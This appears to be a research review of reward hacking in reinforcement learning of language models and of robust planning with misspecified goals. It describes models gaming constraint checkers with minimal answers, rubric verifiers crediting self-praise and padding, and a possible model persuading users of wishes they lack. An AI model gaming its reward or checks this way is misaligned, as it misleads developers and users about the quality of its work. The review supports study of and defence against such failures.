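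Guo and colleagues measured such tricks with trap prompts that they kept out of training. A 7-billion-parameter model fell for as many as 66% of the traps when only simple programs supplied the reward. Having a language model judge the less mechanical constraints, such as style, helped slightly. Guo and colleagues report that a separate check on whether the answer did what the user intended helped much more, cutting the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. This also suggests that the problem is more that the reward leaves out the user's task than that the checker applies the constraints too literally. The evidence is less clear here, though, because a check on intent can catch both an ignored request and a copied placeholder.

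### Does the problem shrink in larger models?

The controlled experiments used small models, but signs of the same trade-off appear in much stronger ones. Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench and found that models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well, scoring 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. All the models tested both with and without constraints did well without them, so they could answer the requests.

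OLMo 3 is a family of open models released in versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. This is better evidence that constraint training makes answers worse than a comparison of finished models, which can't show the cause, partly because some constraints make a good answer much harder to write whatever the training. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning included other tasks as well, so constraints may not account for the whole decline.

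Developers of other models have noticed the side effect and work around it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training on constraints lowered scores on ArenaHard, a test of which answers people prefer, and combines the checker with a reward model to offset this. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), drops the reward model from this stage and moves the stage to the start of reinforcement learning, so that later stages can reverse the side effect. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports steady improvement and less reward hacking in a far larger model, using a reward that combines rules, a reward model and a critique model. This result comes from one training run, with no comparison run that used rules alone.

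Constraint training doesn't always make answers worse. After *SciIF* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with checked constraints, the model got slightly more science answers right (25.7%, up from 24.3%) and met more constraints. In the paper's examples, the model mostly dropped chatty introductions and compressed its answers while still doing the task. Shorter answers are sometimes better, so length alone is a poor measure of harm. But these were easy tasks, where a full answer could fit within the constraints.

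### Agents trained on lists of constraints

Constraint lists seem to work better as rewards when they describe most of the task. TravelPlanner is a set of planning problems in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 180 of these problems. The reward covered the user's stated constraints and commonsense constraints that the agent wasn't told about, such as a rule that journeys must not overlap.

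The best model produced an itinerary that met every constraint in 56.9% of test problems, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5. The trained models also mostly kept or improved their scores on other planning and instruction tests. The reward required a complete itinerary in a set format, so a one-word answer would have earned nothing. But the test used the same kinds of constraint as the reward, so it doesn't show that travellers would like the plans. For example, an itinerary with four museums in three days might well pass even if the traveller wouldn't enjoy it.

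What a model learns also depends on how the reward combines the constraints. TravelPlanner's original scoring checks easy constraints before hard ones. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on this scoring collapsed into unwanted behaviour. They fixed the reward by tying each easy constraint to the hard one it belongs with, so that the check on a traveller's diet follows directly from booking a restaurant. In a separate customer-service task, they removed the agent's option to transfer customers to a human because it consistently led to reward hacking.

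Rewarding a planner for what a traveller wants beyond the listed constraints, such as a pleasant balance of activities, would probably require a language model as judge. *TripScore* (2025) trains travel planners with a reward based only on fixed rules, because a planner could learn to exploit such a judge.

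## Do detailed rubrics remove the problem?

TripScore's reward doesn't use a language model. Developers who train models to give medical advice or explain research can rarely avoid using one, because no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one. They give each prompt its own rubric and have a language model apply it. The rubric covers the content of the task, so one-word answers like those IFTrain produced would earn very little.

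The verifier marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks and the criteria's weights into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a diner with a severe peanut allergy asks for a restaurant tonight, and two answers score as follows.

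| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a restaurant that is open tonight | 3 | met | met |
| Says how the kitchen handles peanut allergies | 3 | met | not met |
| Gives the price | 1 | not met | met |
| Gives the travel time | 1 | not met | met |
| Gives the closing time | 1 | not met | met |
| Explains how to book | 1 | not met | met |
| Undesirable: adds unrelated information | 2 | avoided | avoided |
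| Reward | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

B scores higher, even though it leaves out the diner's one deal-breaker, because its four minor details are worth more points in total. If B also says that the staff are happy to help with special requests, and the verifier counts this as a statement about peanuts, B gets full marks. The rubric also doesn't require the price to be correct, so an invented price earns the same point as a real one.

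### Evidence that rubrics help

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 real chatbot requests. For each request, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each from 0 to 100. The larger model then scored pairs of answers on every item, with help from a program for items that code could check exactly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

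Training on checklist scores was the only method in the study that raised results on all five tests. On InFoBench, which breaks requests down into separate requirements, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When the same judge scored whole answers without a checklist, training on those scores lowered the InFoBench result from 78.1 to 76.1, which is good evidence that the checklist itself helped.

The model learned from pairs of answers that its original version had written, so it couldn't find new ways to exploit the judge during training. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a maximum-weight item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly.

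In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta used reinforcement learning to train a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. Their test has 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by experts, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Training raised the pass rate from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, a test from another group, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3.

In one experiment, an answer earned a reward only if it met the whole rubric. When the reward was instead the fraction of criteria met, the pass rate was 53.6%. The test uses the same all-or-nothing rule as the stricter reward, so the comparison favours that reward. The fractional reward did better on one of the test's three parts, following instructions from earlier in a conversation (64.4%, against 56.4%).

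### Training with a weak verifier and a strong one

Both of these studies mainly compared finished models. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked how the quality of the verifier affected a model during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, but the two runs were otherwise identical. A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers using the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

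Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit. They define the exploitation rate as

weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. The table also shows how often each verifier agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model.

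| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's marks improved much less and then levelled off. The problem also occurred in larger models. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

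The exploitation rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the verifier. An error-prone verifier gives some undeserved credits at every checkpoint, and once real improvement slows, these make up a larger share of new credits. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides a separate check. With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.6. Training with the weak verifier was still a net improvement by this measure, but the steps after 200 undid about a fifth of the gain.

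The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. The strong verifier scored 80 and the weak one about 75. Even a five-point gap on ordinary answers can matter, because training favours answers that a verifier wrongly accepts.

### How verifiers go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error. They found three main types, illustrated here with the restaurant request:

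- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion requires both the price and the travel time, and the verifier credits an answer that gives only the price.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The criterion requires the answer to say whether the kitchen uses peanuts. The answer says only that the restaurant serves grilled fish, and the verifier infers the rest.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The criterion asks about peanut allergies, and the verifier accepts a sentence about gluten-free dishes.

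The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. Simpler criteria might prevent some of the partly met cases, since a criterion with only one requirement can't be partly met. They would help less when a verifier reads too much into an answer.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then calculated how likely the same model was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. When training works, the rubric makes less and less difference to that likelihood. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's marks peaked. The weak verifier's own marks kept rising almost to the end.

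In the same test, the untrained model could meet most of the criteria when it was shown the rubric. The panel scored it 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. After training with the weak verifier, the model never scored above 0.38 in either subject without the rubric. If a planner has someone's list of criteria, reading it may therefore help more than training on thousands of similar lists.

### What an accurate verifier still misses

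Even a perfect verifier can only apply the criteria it is given. To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model to the medical model trained with the strong verifier. When the panel of three models graded 500 pairs of answers with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%.

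The graders without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Replacing the weak verifier with a better one reduced the overall decline from 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science.

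The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% went to accuracy or avoiding something undesirable. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer includes, but can't list every falsehood or digression it should avoid, so an extra paragraph may earn another mark and will rarely lose one. IFTrain had the opposite effect, because every extra sentence was another chance to break a rule.

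Over training, the typical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria for including something that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the model met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many inclusion criteria the model met, so the answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

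These are correlations, and the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and suggest that this smaller decline is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But they tested the same model, which hadn't been trained with HealthBench's rubrics, so the smaller decline must have more to do with the questions than with the balance of those rubrics.

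### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but attributes it to how the reward combines the marks. When the marks are added up, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, as they did for answer B. The researchers first tested this without training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

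They then trained Qwen3-4B and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed rubric for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

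The proposed fix, called a protocol-level rubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a decision. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

In the restaurant example, the first two criteria could form one group worth 6 and the four details another worth 4, with the criterion about unrelated information left on its own. A would still earn 8/12, but B would drop to 6/12.

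| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing the individual criteria was part of the problem. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because answers that were 42% shorter did hardly any better. But the full repair left the model 17 points below where it started. The groups' weights are still added together, so extra material can still raise the score, and the answers were about three times as long as the original model's.

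Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score is simpler and worked just as well in medicine. In science, the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

These results don't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The failure clauses add requirements that the original rubrics lacked, and removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points. The two faults probably reinforce each other, since a summed score rewards extra material and no criterion in the rubric penalises it.

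A milder use of rubrics did much better. Ordinary training on example answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Some of that gain may come from imitating good answers, however they were selected. Still, the result suggests that a rubric can be good enough to choose among a few answers and yet be a poor target for hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

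### Adding the missing criteria

Developers can also look for what a rubric leaves out. In early training runs for *AdvancedIF*, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the verifier accepted them as true. To correct this error, the developers added two missing criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. *AdvancedIF* reports that this solved the problem completely, but gives examples rather than figures.

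They also trained the verifier on expert judgements, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement. This addresses verifier errors more generally than the added criteria, which work only against tricks that someone has noticed.

A model can take a long time to start exploiting some weaknesses in a verifier. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known weaknesses into a verifier, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the weakness in six of eight experiments. On instruction-following tasks, it started exploiting a bonus for particular words after about 116 steps and the bonus for self-praise after 478, so a developer who checked for self-praise after 300 steps would have found nothing wrong.

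*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find omitted and vague rubric criteria before training starts. One language model writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a deliberate flaw. Another confirms that the flaw matters, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia.

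The researchers measured how often the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. The rubrics did so in 77.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual flawed answer, the result fell to 71.7%.

Models trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On one general test, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1 with the repaired rubrics and 71.6 with the best alternative. The study didn't measure reward hacking during training directly. The method depends on a language model to recognise flaws and can repair only those the attacking model finds, so a new check on the continent wouldn't catch a wrong population figure.

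### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but leaves a random selection of its criteria out of the reward at each training step. A trick that satisfies one vague criterion, such as "well-organized", then raises the reward only some of the time. Each step scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

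The researchers trained models with an inexpensive verifier and used a stronger one to mark the models' answers to other sets of questions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Smaller models mostly gained less, and one did not improve in medicine when about half the criteria were dropped. Dropping 30% to 50% usually worked best. At 60%, the medical score fell slightly below the score with all criteria kept.

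Dropout mainly addresses verifier errors. In science, the share of criteria that the weaker verifier credited and the stronger one rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Since every criterion is equally likely to be left out, a rubric that favours long answers will still do so on average.

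Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of leaving criteria out at random. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out in only one step in eight. Leaving them out as a block removes the requirement in half the steps, and this version did better in both subjects and at every model size. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

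### Are graders without a rubric a sound standard?

The finding that rubric training can make answers worse overall depends partly on graders that don't see the rubric. But the graders that Mahmoud and colleagues used had their own list of five qualities to rate, including conciseness, and were told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims regardless of how many true ones accompanied them, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it builds some of the preference for short answers into the test.

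Different graders can also reach opposite conclusions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two language models compare answers from before and after training with a weighted sum. The table shows how often each one preferred the original model's answers, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
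| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both graders judge that training made the medicine answers worse and the writing answers better. They disagree about how training affected the science answers.

These graders can also reward a trained model's bad habits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model that learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of following instructions. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, it scored 10.5, about the same as the original model (10.3) and above one trained without the planted weakness (8.5). The researchers suspect that the grader gave higher scores to the same features that the faulty verifier had rewarded.

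Most checks against human experts cover individual criteria. When applying HealthBench's shared criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62, against 0.65). Neither study reports a similar check for judging which of two whole answers is better.

A grader without the rubric is still useful because the model hasn't trained against it. If it starts rating older versions of the model above newer ones while the training reward keeps rising, there is good reason to stop and read the answers. Deciding whether the newer answers are really worse would take blind comparisons by physicians or the people who asked the questions. Using the grader as the reward instead would make it another proxy for the model to exploit.

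## How can a planner act well on a goal list that may be wrong?

Better rubrics and graders remove some errors, but the goal list may still be wrong. A planner can allow for this by treating the list as evidence of what the person wants, by asking questions before it acts, or by searching less hard for the highest-scoring plan. Each approach leaves some errors uncorrected.

### Treating the list as evidence

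Inverse reward design infers what someone probably wants from the reward they wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target. She rewards short routes, and rewards dirt paths more than grass, which works well on the lawns and paths she has in mind. She doesn't think of lava, so she includes no penalty for it. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive through lava to reach the target sooner.

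Many other rewards would have worked just as well on Alice's lawns and paths, including some with a huge penalty for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they are thinking of, which is called the training world. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that w is the true reward:

P(w | stated reward, training world) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

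- w is a possible true reward, written as a weight for each feature, such as dirt, grass or lava.
- P(w) is how probable w was before Alice stated her reward.
- φ is how much of each feature the robot meets in the training world when it follows the stated reward. The product w·φ is therefore how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward.
- β is how reliably people choose good rewards.
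- Z(w) is the total of exp(β × w·φ) over all the rewards Alice could have stated.

The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whichever reward Alice states. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's uncertainty about lava doesn't change.

The same formula works for the invented diner. Suppose the diner could also have added "within 15 minutes" but didn't, and the planner starts with even odds that each minute of travel takes either 0 or 0.4 points off a restaurant's value to the diner. If the diner was thinking of local restaurants, all five minutes away, the limit would have made no difference, so leaving it out is no evidence either way and the odds stay even.

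If the diner was thinking of P, Q and S, stating the limit would have changed the choice from P to Q. That change would raise utility from 3 to 21 if each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.4 points, and leave it at 23 if travel doesn't matter to the diner. With β = 0.1, a diner who minds travel would leave out the limit 14% of the time, and one who doesn't would leave it out 50% of the time. Leaving it out therefore lowers the probability that travel matters from 50% to 22%. An omitted condition is evidence that the person doesn't care about it only if they were thinking of a situation where it would matter.

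Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot use these probabilities to draw a sample of possible rewards, then choose the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Maximising the average reward would amount to planning with a single reward again. In their experiments, the training maps had no lava and the test maps had 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava far less often than the literal one, even when the robot had no label for lava and received only a list of 50 sensor readings for each square. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, because it could mistake lava for a target.

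The method mainly corrects omissions about situations the designer never considered. It can't correct a reward that is wrong in the training world, and it fails if the true reward isn't among the possibilities the planner considers. It also assumes that designers' errors are random, but designers may repeatedly leave out the same kinds of goal.

Caution can also make a planner miss good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Caution wouldn't help the diner get R either, because even a planner that doubted the 3.8 cutoff would plan for the worst case, which is that the diner meant it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing such errors.

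### Finding situations where the list fails

A cautious robot may avoid lava without Alice ever learning that she forgot it. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, look for such gaps during development, using a simulated self-driving car:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few traffic situations.
2. A program uses inverse reward design to estimate which true rewards are plausible.
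3. It samples other situations and picks the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.
4. The designer watches what the car does there and revises the reward. The process then repeats.

The program tends to find failures without searching for them directly, presumably because the plausible rewards disagree most in those situations. One failure was on a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. A simple measure of difficulty, based on how close the other cars and obstacles were, would have rated that road as easy.

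In simulations, the method produced better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing the most difficult ones. He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds, and counted violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and staying on the road. Their method led to the fewest violations. Some of the failures that experts rated worst broke none of these rules, including several in which the car only just avoided a collision. The study was small, and the experts all came from the researchers' own institution.

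Designers can revise one reward until it works everywhere, or write a separate reward for each new situation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) takes the second approach and combines the separate rewards by treating each as an observation about the true reward. According to He and Dragan, this burdens the designer less.

This kind of search can expose an omission before anyone uses the planner, so the designer can add a feature that the reward lacked. But it needs a simulator or a large collection of realistic situations, and it can't reveal a problem with lava if the collection contains no lava.

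### Asking the question that matters most

A planner can also ask about what it doesn't know. It needn't settle everything, because many uncertainties make no difference to which plan is best. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose plans and questions by minimax regret. A plan's regret under a given reward is

regret = value of the best plan under that reward − value of this plan

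The planner finds each plan's highest regret over all the rewards still possible, then picks the plan whose highest regret is lowest.

Suppose the diner's planner keeps the rating rule, so its options are P, Q and S, and gives no credit for ratings above 3.8. It subtracts half a point for each dollar. The right deduction for each minute of travel is uncertain and could be either 0 or 0.4 points.

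| Restaurant | Total cost if travel doesn't matter | Total cost at 0.4 per minute | Regret if travel doesn't matter | Regret at 0.4 per minute | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | 35 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Q | 19 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| S | 35 | 39 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

The planner picks Q. It can remove the remaining regret by asking, "Would you travel 45 minutes further to save $8?" If the diner says yes, P is best, and if not, Q is. The answer settles the choice for any true cost of a minute between 0 and 0.4, since S is never the best of the three. But minimax regret protects the diner only against the uncertainties that the planner includes, and R still fails the rating rule, so the planner never compares it with Q.

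Users of Regan and Boutilier's program answer questions about whether the reward for taking some action in some situation is at least a certain amount. The program prioritises uncertain rewards that matter a lot to the current plan or to the plan that could outperform it by the most. In tests on random problems with 50 unknown rewards, on average it found a nearly optimal plan within 50 questions and could prove that it had an optimal one within 100. By then, 68% of the original uncertainty remained, but none of it affected the choice of plan. Always choosing the reward with the widest range of possible values reduced the uncertainty to 16% but lowered regret more slowly.

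In a larger problem about dividing computing resources between servers, the program asked about only 12% of the 900 unknown rewards, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Few people would answer that many. The simulated respondents also always answered correctly, while real people may confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good its consequences are, the same confusion that made an agent stay at an instrumental goal. Regan and Boutilier recognise this problem but don't address it in their model.

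Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) apply minimax regret to side effects. Their planner changes only the features of the world that the user has said it may change, and it asks about others when permission to change them could lead to a better plan. For example, a cleaning robot would ask about a vase that blocks a useful route but not about one in an empty corner. This protects things the user did not tell the robot to leave alone, provided the robot can represent them.

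### Language models that ask questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method that gives a language model the conversation so far and tells it to ask the user whatever would be most informative. In different versions, the model asks open-ended questions, asks yes-or-no questions, or invents examples for the user to judge.

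The experiments covered three subjects: which articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) describe a study of 388 people. Participants spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, labelling ready-made examples or writing their own description of what they wanted. GPT-4 then used this information to predict their answers to new cases. Each combination of subject and method had about 20 to 30 participants.

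Open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than the other methods for articles and emails, and about equally good ones for moral judgements. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three subjects, although the moral result could be due to chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

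In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with people's own descriptions than with no information from them. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A planner that treated the written rule as a hard constraint would have rejected an address the participant considered valid.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed what people wanted. People who had answered questions judged the new cases much like people who had written descriptions. This is reassuring, but comparing group averages could miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. A larger limitation is that the model only predicted judgements of a fixed set of cases, and good average predictions don't guarantee a good plan when a planner searches thousands of options.

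Questions work less well when people haven't yet formed a preference. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for an essay with "a unique tone" but can't say what kind. They realise that they want something restrained but personal only after seeing drafts that are too emotional or too distant.

Kim and colleagues built simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from vague to specific. A user who knows only that a story should include an animal can't ask for a cat. If the model asks about a pet or writes a draft that contains one, the user discovers the wish for a pet and can then discover the wish for a cat. Near misses also help, because they gradually narrow the possibilities. The model earns one point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long response.

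They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. The table shows the creative-writing results after five exchanges. Both scores leave out some wishes that were too easy or too hard to be useful for comparing models. The trained versions shown are those that discovered the most.

| Model | Version | Wishes discovered | Specific wishes met in the final text |
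|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Told to help users discover wishes | 39.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 38.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Told to help users discover wishes | 37.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained | 42.4% | 28.4% |

Merely telling Llama to help made it worse, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. This agrees with the ReSHAPE finding that showing plans worked better than asking about single attributes. The trained Llama discovered more wishes than the original but met slightly fewer of them, so discovering more wishes doesn't always produce a better text.

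In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained Qwen model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the one with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, which is weak evidence about which model people preferred. Participants praised the trained model's suggestions, but some found the options overwhelming or too standardised.

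Kim and colleagues' simulated users can discover only wishes that are already in their tree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have no initial direction, in which case the assistant has more influence over what they come to want. A model trained on the same reward with real people might learn to persuade them that they have requirements they would not otherwise have formed, and the simulation can't detect this.

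### Searching less hard

If a planner can't find out which parts of the list are wrong, it can limit how far it exploits them. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in 2016, called quantilisation. The planner starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a competent travel agent might suggest, and keeps the fraction q with the highest scores. It then picks one of these at random instead of automatically taking the highest-scoring plan.

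Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary plans is disastrous and q is 1%. Even if every disastrous plan scores above all the others, the planner picks one at most 1% of the time, whereas a planner that always took the highest-scoring plan would pick one every time. In general, the expected harm from quantilisation is at most 1/q times the expected harm from picking an ordinary plan at random. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, mild selection like this would have avoided the losses from extreme search.

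The guarantee depends on ordinary plans being safe. It also applies to only one choice at a time. If each trip carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 trips is 63%. Quantilisation also doesn't identify what the person left out of the list, so if many ordinary plans involve long journeys, the diner may still be sent on one.

Training methods often have a similar safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, derives a limit on the harm that remains. If d is the KL divergence from the original behaviour and the proxy's errors span a range of width M, then

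change in average (proxy score − true score) ≤ M × √(d ÷ 2)

The limit can be too loose to be useful. If both scores run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. Best-of-4 selection can have a divergence of up to 0.64, and the formula then allows a change of 1.13. If the proxy was accurate on average before selection, the gap can't exceed 1 anyway, so the formula rules out nothing.

Wahi also describes a case where staying close to normal behaviour doesn't help. A model can give five possible answers, and best-of-n selection samples it n times and keeps the answer that a proxy scores highest. Proxy A overrates answers that are rare before selection, while proxy B overrates the most common one. The table gives average scores calculated from Wahi's numbers.

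| Answers drawn | Proxy A | True score with A | Proxy B | True score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Eight draws are best with proxy A, but even two do harm with proxy B because the worst answer was already common. A penalty for unusual behaviour does little to prevent a bad plan that is already common.

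### Can anyone tell in advance where harm begins?

The table also shows why it's hard to decide when to stop. The proxy score doesn't fall in either case, so nobody can tell from it that the right number of draws is eight for one proxy and one for the other. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance where harm begins. Whether more optimisation helps or hurts depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong, and nobody can calculate that without a formula for what people want. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation firmly, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

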